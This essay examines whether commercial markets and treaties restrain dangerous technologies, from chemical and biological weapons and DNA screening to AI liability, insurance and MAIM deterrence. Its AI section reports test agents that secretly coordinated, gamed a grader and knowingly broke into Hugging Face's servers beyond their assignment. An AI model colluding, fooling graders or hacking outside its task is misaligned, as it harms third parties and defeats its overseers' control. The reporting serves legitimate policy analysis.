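The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its negotiators could not put every chemical company in the world under inspection, so they sorted chemicals by how close they are to being weapons and how much ordinary business depends on them. At a hearing published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Senator Joe Biden explained what this would mean for American companies.

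| Chemicals | Commercial use | Who has to report | Expected number in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and some of their direct ingredients | Little or none | Makers and users | 11 facilities |
| Schedule 2: other direct ingredients | Limited | Makers and users, mostly of more than 1 ton | Fewer than 35 facilities |
| Schedule 3: indirect ingredients | Wide | Makers, importers and exporters of more than 30 tons | About 100 facilities |
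| Most other organic chemicals | Very wide | Makers of more than 200 tons, or 30 tons for some types | Up to 1,800 companies |

Companies declare what they make, and inspectors visit some of them to check. Most of the 1,800 companies in the last row would only have to tick a box to show roughly how much they produced. Oil refineries, breweries and plastics makers did not have to report at all. In effect, the negotiators picked out a part of this very highly integrated industry small enough for inspectors to manage.

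A government that suspects another member of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. The inspected country can't refuse, but it can negotiate over which rooms and records the inspectors see, an arrangement called managed access. It could cover a control panel, for example, if it showed in some other way that the plant wasn't making weapons. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The threat of inspection may deter cheating, or governments may not want to accuse one another on evidence they would have to defend.

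Some American companies were still worried. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, in Texas, agreed at the hearing that a visitor might learn Dixie's process just by seeing the equipment's layout or operating temperature. William Reinsch, a Commerce Department official, replied that the government would ask the company what it wanted to hide and negotiate an agreement to keep inspectors away from it. He added that Dixie would face no inspections for at least three years.

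### Why chemical companies wanted the treaty

The main trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had helped write the inspection rules and tested them in working plants. Its president, Frederick Webber, told the senators that the industry had made protecting confidential business information its top priority and had succeeded. He also said that supporting the treaty was the right thing to do.

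The industry also had money at stake, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. A White House fact sheet, reproduced as FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, cites the association's estimate that these restrictions could put $600 million a year in sales at risk if the United States did not join. That was about 1% of the industry's exports.

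The trade restrictions help explain why the industry pressed the Senate to act in 1997, but it had already supported a ban for more than a decade. *Opting Out of the Iron Triangle* (Winzoski 2011) traces that earlier support to the industry's reputation. In the 1960s chemical companies had lobbied against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The scandal over Agent Orange followed. The US military had sprayed this herbicide in Vietnam, and veterans blamed it for their illnesses. By 1990 companies were refusing to sell the Army an ingredient it needed for new nerve-gas weapons.

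Here a market incentive for safety worked even though the weapon itself had no commercial market. The companies had little to gain from selling to the Army and a lot to lose if the public linked their medicines and fertilisers with nerve gas. The treaty also let them keep nearly all their business, and they might have fought it much harder if it had banned something they sold in large quantities.

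The Senate approved the convention in April 1997. The OPCW (2023), which carries out the inspections, confirmed on 7 July 2023 that the United States had destroyed the last weapon in any member's declared stockpile, at a plant in Kentucky. Members had declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents in all.

A state may have chemical weapons that it hasn't declared. Syria kept or remade some of its sarin after joining the convention. In 2018 someone used a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which had finished destroying its declared stockpile the year before. Russia denied responsibility. A few grams of poison are much easier to hide than thousands of tonnes, so the convention has done more to prevent chemical warfare than to prevent assassinations.

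### The Tokyo subway attack

The convention was also designed mainly with governments in mind. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, built its own chemical plant near Mount Fuji in the early 1990s and bought supplies through companies it controlled. In June 1994 its members released sarin in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a case against the cult. The attack killed eight people. The police suspected a local man who had reported the poisoning and whose wife was among the victims.

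Later that year, investigators found traces linked to sarin near the cult's compound, but the police did not raid it. On 20 March 1995, days before an expected raid, cult members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. The attack killed 13 people and sent thousands to hospital.

The convention was not yet in force, and its inspectors probably wouldn't have found the plant even if it had been, because they rely on governments to tell them where to look and the cult was hiding from its own government. The thresholds that protect small businesses also leave small purchases unchecked. The convention might still have helped by requiring its members to make chemical weapons a crime for private citizens. Japan had no law that specifically banned making sarin until April 1995, a month after the attack.

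Stopping a group like Aum is mostly a job for the police and for suppliers who notice odd orders. Japan's police had two warnings in 1994 and acted too late on both. The cult's limited skill did more than the police to keep the death toll down. It had money and trained scientists, but its sarin was crude, and its anthrax and botulinum toxin attacks failed.

### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

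On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. His advisers thought the weapons had some use. American tests over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs could infect people across a very large area.

Biological weapons added little to what the United States already had. Its nuclear weapons could already deter a biological attack. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, so generals had trouble fitting them into their plans. Biological weapons were also cheap compared with nuclear weapons, so poorer countries stood to gain more from them than a superpower did. By continuing its programme, the United States risked showing those countries how well the weapons worked.

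Public opinion also mattered. People, including scientists, were protesting against the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died in Utah near a site where the Army tested nerve agents. Winzoski found in *The effects of American scientific communities and industry* that microbiologists had a significant effect on policy in the 1960s, and that scientists have most influence when they know senior politicians personally. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who later investigated the Sverdlovsk outbreak, had been a colleague of Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger at Harvard.

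No company was selling germ weapons to the public, so nobody had to give up a profitable product. Nixon could also end the programme by himself, because the government owned it. But the decision was also fairly easy because his military didn't much want the weapons.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, making or keeping germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory can therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The convention has no inspectors to check which purpose a laboratory has. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself.

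The Soviet Union joined the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, whose official purpose was to make medicines and vaccines. It did make some, but its institutes also developed weapons, and tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Biopreparat is a very clear example of low distinguishability, because its civilian work was real and used much of the same equipment as its weapons work.

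The Soviet germ weapons program shows that removing commercial profit isn't enough to keep a state from pursuing a weapon. Nobody in the Soviet Union could get rich by selling germ weapons, but Soviet leaders wanted them anyway. Some officials reportedly thought the United States was only pretending to have ended its own program.

### The inspections that never happened

From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added checks to the treaty. Governments would have declared the laboratories and factories that could make weapons, accepted some visits and allowed investigations when another member suspected cheating. Each government would have had to accept at home any inspection it wanted to make abroad. According to NTI, an American non-profit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, the inspections had to be thorough enough to reassure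 governments without frightening drug companies.

Inspecting a company without exposing its trade secrets is harder in biology than in chemistry. A chemical inspector can take a sample of a product without taking the process that made it. But a drug company may have spent years breeding the microbe that makes its product, and anyone who leaves with a few living cells can grow more. Limits by weight don't help much, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from one small tube within days. Biological inspectors would have had no equivalent of nuclear material accounts, in which missing kilograms are a sign of trouble.

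PhRMA, the main American drug companies' association, and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) both supported yearly declarations and investigations of suspected cheating. The companies were much less willing to accept routine visits. They had become warier in 1994, when the State Department mishandled arrangements for Russian experts to visit a Pfizer plant.

The United States rejected the protocol on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Mahley (2001), argued in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* that the draft would not make cheating easier to detect and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". Dando and Whitby (2025) report that Mahley later raised another concern, that many countries were treating the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for the protocol. The talks collapsed that summer (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in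 Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). According to Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, other governments knew that the Americans disliked the draft, but few expected them to reject the whole form of the negotiations too.

Researchers disagree about how much the drug industry was to blame. Harris, in *Concluding Observations*, cites the industry's opposition to inspections as an example of economic interests blocking control. Winzoski finds that companies played only a minor part in the decision. Both could be partly right, because the industry pressed for limits that weakened the inspections, and American officials then complained that the inspections were too weak to catch anyone.

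But companies can't have been the only reason. Mahley also mentioned national security, and the government had its own secrets to keep from inspectors. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the United States had been running secret biological defence projects, including one that built a small germ factory from equipment bought on the open market. The Bush administration was also sceptical of arms control treaties in general, a kind of political cause that Vaynman and Volpe leave out.

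It is hard to know whether better preparation would have saved the protocol. The chemical industry had spent many years testing inspections before the Senate voted on the chemical weapons treaty. CSIS, a Washington research institute, later brought together more than a dozen senior people from the drug and biotechnology industries to plan similar trial inspections. Their involvement suggests that some companies thought the problem of trade secrets could be solved, but the protocol had already failed by then.

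### Where the talks stand in 2026

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 2022 to discuss verification again, along with several other ways to strengthen the treaty. By the end of August 2026, they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text of their draft report (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). The last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December (United Nations, *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session*, 2026), and a conference in 2027 will then consider the report.

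The remaining text includes some of the hardest questions, and every country has to agree to it. Iran and Russia have objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions, and American diplomats have questioned whether it should mention "legally-binding" verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that governments also disagree about trade. Some want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme.

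The draft proposes another working group to discuss what verification might cover, so even a successful session would not send out inspectors. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, has already heard individual delegates wonder whether to work through the Geneva Protocol instead. That would mean investigating the use of biological weapons rather than looking for them beforehand. Use is easier to detect than possession, but people may already be ill by the time it is detected.

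### Sellers of DNA as a checkpoint

While governments negotiate, companies do some of the checking. Researchers can order pieces of DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want. Most orders are for ordinary research, but someone could order part of a dangerous virus. Many suppliers therefore compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If either check raises a concern, an expert reviews the order and may refuse it.

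Several of the largest suppliers agreed on common rules for this in 2009, and the American government published voluntary guidance the following year. Like enrichment plants, suppliers make a good checkpoint because there are far fewer of them than laboratories, and nobody has to search the customers' buildings.

Screening orders costs the supplier money and does almost nothing for the customer. Suppose two companies can supply the same piece of DNA for $100 an order, including $4 for screening. A company that stops screening can charge $96 and deliver sooner, since no order has to wait for an expert. Its customers are no worse off, because if somebody misuses the DNA to start an epidemic, the disease will spread among people who never bought any. This externality is harder to deal with than the faulty heater, because honest customers have no reason to prefer the careful company and a dangerous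 customer has a strong reason to avoid it.

Voluntary screening has also worked badly in at least one test. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, disguised to get past the checks, from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them sent the order. The test shows that a determined customer had little trouble finding a seller, though the fragments were harmless on their own and the suppliers might have refused a more dangerous or undisguised order.

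A law requiring every supplier to screen its orders would remove the careless companies' advantage, at least within one country. In 2024 the American government chose a milder approach and told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise that policy. Funding rules give suppliers a commercial reason to screen, because those that don't could lose university customers. But the rules don't cover customers who pay with private money, and they are the ones who most need checking. Laboratories could also eventually bypass the suppliers altogether by using machines to make their own DNA.

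### Mirror bacteria

Scientists have tried to stop the development of mirror bacteria before anyone had a product to sell. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. Nobody has made one, and in 2024 experts thought it would take at least another decade.

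In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, might be extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to it. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists, some of whom had previously been trying to make mirror cells, recommended that nobody make a mirror bacterium unless new evidence showed that it would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for the work.

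The warning rests on reasoning about an organism that doesn't exist, and it could be wrong. A mirror bacterium might grow too slowly outside a laboratory to do much harm. But researchers can't safely test this by releasing one, and they would lose fairly little by stopping now. They have found it harder to agree on where to stop. Mirror molecules can't reproduce, and they might make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The scientists therefore wanted research on these molecules to continue, but some of the same tools could eventually help someone build a whole mirror cell.

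### Is it easier to give up a technology when nobody profits from it?

The absence of a commercial market probably makes a destructive technology easier to control. No company lobbied to continue work on mirror bacteria or to save the American germ weapons in 1969. But the Soviet germ weapons programme had no commercial profits either, and it grew for almost two decades after the government had promised not to have one. Without a market, companies have no profits to protect by opposing a ban, but a government that wants the weapon badly enough is the most powerful possible opponent.

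Profit can help a ban if it comes from products the ban allows. Chemical companies made their money from medicines, plastics and pesticides, and a treaty against nerve gas protected those sales. They also had engineers who could work out how to run inspections in a real factory. Nobody has such practical experience with mirror bacteria, because there are no factories to inspect.

Controls are harder for DNA suppliers to accept because they apply to the product being sold, so every precaution adds to its price. Suppliers and their customers can still accept rules that also apply to competitors, as long as the rules are cheap enough. The same problem could arise with mirror bacteria if a company found that they were the cheapest way to make mirror-image drugs. Investors and perhaps patients would then support the company, and the scientists would be asking it to give up a product rather than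 an idea.

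## Does selling AI give its makers a reason to keep it safe?

Selling AI gives its makers a reason to keep it safe when unsafe behaviour would drive customers away. A business that lets an AI model handle its accounts wants one that follows instructions, so a developer can earn more by making its models do so. The developer has less reason to prevent harm to people who are not its customers, and no financial reason to take account of losses beyond what it could pay.

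### Why commerce might be enough

Armies want warheads for their destructive power, whereas most people who buy AI want it to do no damage. Many of the newest products are agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent that deletes the wrong files costs its user money immediately, and the user can switch to a competitor's model. Much of the research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, therefore also improves the product.

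AI also fails often enough for engineers to learn from its failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company, which makes ChatGPT, gave some staff a model designed for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught, so the company paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

The leading companies have a lot to lose, too. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors will want to know what could go wrong. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treats misbehaving AI as an operational risk that grows as agents get access to real systems and could lead to lawsuits and tighter regulation. In Shavell's model of firms that can't pay for all the harm they cause, richer firms take more care, so an AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars should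 be more careful than an electricity company worth ten billion.

### Why it might not be

Customers also want the most capable model as soon as possible. Suppose one more month of testing would halve the yearly risk of a $5 trillion catastrophe, from 0.1% to 0.05%. This would save society $2.5 billion in expected harm. A company worth $500 billion would save only $250 million, because it can't lose more than it has. If the delay would cost it $1 billion in sales lost to rivals, it will release the model now.

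Now suppose all the companies agreed to wait. None would lose customers to the others, so the delay might cost each only $100 million, and waiting would be worthwhile even for a selfish company. But any one company could still gain $1 billion by breaking the agreement. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff in September about possibly coordinating a safety pause with rivals. Siddiqui adds that the companies may find it hard to agree.

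Some of the worst harms would come from customers who got what they wanted from the product. The group in Yemen that used Claude in its missile work, for example, had no reason to switch to a safer brand. Shareholders lose the same amount whether the company goes bankrupt or civilisation ends, so they have no extra financial reason to prevent the worse outcome. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* illustrated this with a mock prospectus warning investors that the company's products might cause civilisation to collapse.

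Some people inside the companies take this possibility seriously. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's comments and put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, though he considers the risk from current models low.

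### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

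*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents soon worked out how to produce the proof without doing the tasks. They expected an automated grader to read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety group.

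The agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they hoped to find records of other test runs there. They were looking more for clues about how the grader worked than for answers. They got into the company's servers on 11 July, and about 700 agents eventually took part. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment, but they joined anyway, mostly to help the group cheat. The check they were trying to fool was never in OpenAI's version of the test.

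Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found out about the attack well after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI.

Customers could have done little to prevent any of this. The main model involved was an internal one that nobody had bought, and the victim was an outsider, like the neighbour upstairs from a faulty heater. Developers also test models with some safeguards removed, so a model can be more dangerous in the laboratory than as a product. Persistence was part of the problem too. Customers pay for agents that keep trying when a task is hard because they are more useful, but such agents also have more chances to do something nobody wanted.

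Even if the attack hurt OpenAI's reputation with the public, the company didn't obviously lose business over it. By 11 September OpenAI had launched a new model, GPT-6 Astra, and Siddiqui reports that heavy use of the model led the company to stop taking new subscribers for its $200 plan. Some cautious businesses may have left without saying so.

Customers can also punish a company for being careful. Anthropic had insisted on limits to how the US military could use Claude. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Department of War (the Defense Department) had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models since their dispute.

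### Who gets to investigate

The Hugging Face investigation supports the hope that people can learn from small failures, but it also shows how much that learning depends on the company. OpenAI let the three researchers work on its premises for six days and gave them about 1,300 unredacted records of agents' work, though many records were missing a small part of the activity. The researchers took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs.

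Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They said this had affected some of their wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. Air accident investigators don't need an invitation from the airline, which makes their reports more credible.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. OpenAI has since taken a step towards this. In November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. That should make problems harder to hide, but OpenAI could presumably end the arrangement.

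### OpenAI's pauses

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring, and that its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. OpenAI's rules required a pause once a model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and the company had decided that Astra did. It said the new safeguards it announced at the same time were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, although the break-in had shown how urgent they were.

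This is evidence for voluntary restraint, because OpenAI kept a promise that it knew would slow it down. But the company also sets the rules, and it was already rewriting them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the old document dated from 2023.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause it also delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Astra had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

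OpenAI set out the new rules in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Staff must also review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools.

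These changes are substantial and expensive, and they deal with the stage of development that customers never see. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports a computing bill that a less careful rival could avoid. Anthropic, usually the more openly cautious of the two companies, said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary and pointed to a 186-page risk report. It may have been right about its own models. But a company that pauses can't count on its rivals to do the same, whatever their reasons.

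OpenAI seems to accept that voluntary rules aren't enough. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that companies should have to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced training. It would like these documents to become full safety cases, the structured arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, but admits that this is still an aspiration. Models behave in more complicated ways at each new level of capability, which limits how much engineers can learn from earlier models' failures.

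### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the July attack was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. It accuses the company of putting growth ahead of safety and leaving outsiders to pay for protection from its experiments. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give the state full details.

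Bonta wants the court to declare OpenAI a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A company spokesman replied that the state was singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had added. As of early December, the court had not ruled on any of the claims.

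OpenAI's reply doesn't address the charge that it was careless. But if the whole industry has the problem, a case against one company will solve only part of it.

A court order to improve testing could work where the threat of damages wouldn't, because a company has to obey the order however much money it has. The state can also seek an order without finding an injured customer or waiting for a disaster.

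The state's case rests partly on the claim that OpenAI gave misleading public assurances about monitoring and secure testing. If that argument succeeds, voluntary promises about safety will carry some legal weight, but companies might also promise less. A company facing dozens of attorneys general also has a reason to keep quiet about its next small failure, although a court can demand its internal papers, as courts did with the asbestos companies.

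### Who can sue over AI

The California case is unusual because it concerns harm to people other than users. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to users, including children. Florida sued first, and the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* says the company marketed ChatGPT aggressively while hiding serious risks. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into the product. States have mostly relied on older laws in these cases, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicts that others will adapt Kentucky's use of consumer-protection and privacy law.

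American courts haven't settled whether AI software counts as a product. If it does, its maker can be liable for defects even without having been careless. A European Union directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. People injured by a defective product will then be able to claim even if they didn't buy it. But they will still have to link the harm to the product, which will be hard when someone has used a model to help with one step of an attack.

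### What insurers will cover

Insurers have become reluctant to cover AI. In July they seemed to be preparing to exclude it (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most business customers hadn't checked whether they were still covered (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). Many other policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

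According to EconoFact, the insurers are cautious because they have no reliable record of past incidents from which to set a price, and because they fear that the costs could be extremely high. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share sale that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance didn't even cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

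A lack of insurance could make AI developers more careful or less. An uninsured developer has to pay for accidents itself, so it has more reason to avoid them, up to the limit of its wealth. But it also has no insurer asking how it tests its models. Exclusions in other companies' policies may put some pressure on developers, because a hospital that can't insure itself against an AI system's mistakes may ask the developer to bear the cost. Anthropic discloses in its prospectus that it has made some promises of this kind with no upper limit.

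In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) worries mainly that businesses will be slow to adopt AI they can't insure, and he wants government to help build an insurance market. The effect of such a market on AI safety would depend on whether insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones.

### Paying for a catastrophe in advance

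The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts use punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to deal with harms too large for any company to pay for. After a smaller accident, a court would make the company pay extra for the catastrophe the same carelessness might have caused.

Suppose a company's models have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of harm, an expected cost of $500 million a year. Suppose the same weaknesses also cause a small accident about once every five years. If a court adds $2.5 billion to the damages for each small accident, the company will pay an average of $500 million a year. It can afford this, so it would take the full risk into account before any catastrophe happened.

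Nobody knows the real numbers, which makes the idea hard to apply. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, so a break-in that did $10 million of damage would usually support an award of less than $100 million. American courts also usually require malice or recklessness, a condition Weil would relax. The larger the penalty for a small accident, the more a company gains by hiding it, so the idea works best for accidents that outsiders are bound to notice, as Hugging Face did.

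Cristian Trout, another researcher, suggested copying the nuclear industry's liability rules. AI developers would be liable for the worst accidents whether or not they had been careless, but only up to a limit, and they would have to insure themselves for that amount. Compulsory insurance would guarantee victims some money. It would do less for safety if premiums were as low as those American reactor owners pay, which are too small to change how the owners behave. If a law required more cover than insurers will sell, companies would have to stop developing advanced AI unless the government provided the rest.

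### A release and a launch

Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Altman or Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She finds the comparison useful because it highlights how much depends on one person's judgement. Some members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to make the decision.

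Gibbons quotes two experts, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, who reply that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the public release of "a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". A president who orders a launch intends to destroy something, and the missiles can arrive within half an hour, whereas a company that releases a model expects most people to use it for ordinary work. Gibbons accepts that the harm would come later, through people who misuse the model.

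An AI release is easier to correct than a nuclear strike. A company can start with a few trusted customers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model, unless it has published the weights. But a company is also more likely to make a bad decision, because its head approves several releases a year and loses sales by waiting. No president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945, and none stood to earn money from one.

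Company heads also do not have quite the same freedom as a president. In June Anthropic had to send staff to Washington to argue against an export control on its models. But requiring a second person to approve each release would not have prevented the July attack, because that attack followed a decision to run a test.

### Where the incentive runs out

| Harm | Who suffers | The developer's commercial reason to prevent it |
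|---|---|---|
| An agent ignores a business customer's instructions | The customer | Strong, because the customer notices and can leave |
| A chatbot encourages a vulnerable user to hurt themselves | The user | Moderate, because users may not see the danger and lawsuits come later |
| An agent under test breaks into another company | An outsider | Weak from sales, stronger if courts impose costs |
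| A customer uses a model to attack other people | Strangers | Weak, because the customer is satisfied and the harm is hard to trace |
| A catastrophe larger than the company's assets | Almost everyone | Stops at what the company could lose |

Selling AI sometimes gives developers a reason to protect people who aren't their customers. The disobedience that led agents into Hugging Face's servers would also frustrate paying customers, so a developer that fixes it for commercial reasons makes outsiders safer too. This helps only if the developer fixes it before testing gets out of control, and only if the customer's intentions are harmless. If a customer wants help with an attack, an obedient model is more dangerous, and the developer has to turn away business to prevent the harm.

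## Could deterrence restrain the development of advanced AI?

Threats of sabotage could probably slow a government that was trying to dominate its rivals through AI, because the data centres it would need are large and easy to damage. It is less clear that such threats could make the government give up. For that, it would have to know what would provoke an attack, and its rivals would have to notice the project in time and accept some risk of war to stop it.

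### What MAIM threatens

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument for MAIM and answers its critics.

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The only country that had it might develop new weapons faster than others could respond, and might even become able to destroy its rivals' nuclear forces. An American promise to use such a system peacefully would do little to reassure Russia. Governments that foresaw this would want to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded, and MAIM is an attempt to turn that motive into an orderly threat.

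MAIM is meant to stop only some AI projects. Hendrycks's main example of one worth sabotaging is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. This could turn a country's lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. People might also lose control of the resulting systems, so even that country's allies would have reason to object.

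The threat would come in steps.

| Step | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Find out what the project is doing, and perhaps steal the model |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoil a training run |
| Open cyberattack | Disable a data centre or its power supply |
| Physical attack | Bomb the data centre |
| Wider hostilities | Attack things that have nothing to do with AI |

Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis tests the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence. Abecassis notes that an attacker that doesn't know whether a mild step will work can find out before trying a harsher one. Abecassis also recalls an earlier version of the idea that, unlike MAIM in its simplest form, needed a treaty. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI called for an international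 ban on the most advanced AI development, whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also suggested ways to keep the arrangement stable. Governments would explain the steps in advance and keep talking about which projects they found threatening. They would build large data centres away from cities, avoid fortifying them in ways that looked like preparation for a breakaway, and eventually let rivals check what the computers were doing. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM will hold for some years, until governments can move to something easier to verify.

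### Why the threat comes first

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is mainly deterrence by denial, because it threatens to stop a country from developing advanced AI, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation if a country uses a weapon.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason for acting early. Say that a nuclear first strike costs I to mount and has a probability π of destroying the other side's ability to retaliate. If it fails, retaliation does damage D. The strike breaks even when the prize for success, V, is

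V = (I + (1 − π)·D) / π

With I at 10 and D at 1,000, a strike that has a 10% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is at least 9,100. If the chance rises to 90%, a prize of about 122 is enough. With no possibility of retaliation, the figure falls to 10. In this model, the loser of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all mental tasks, can't retaliate against the winner. If that is right, threatening to respond afterwards is useless, and a rival has to act before the race is won.

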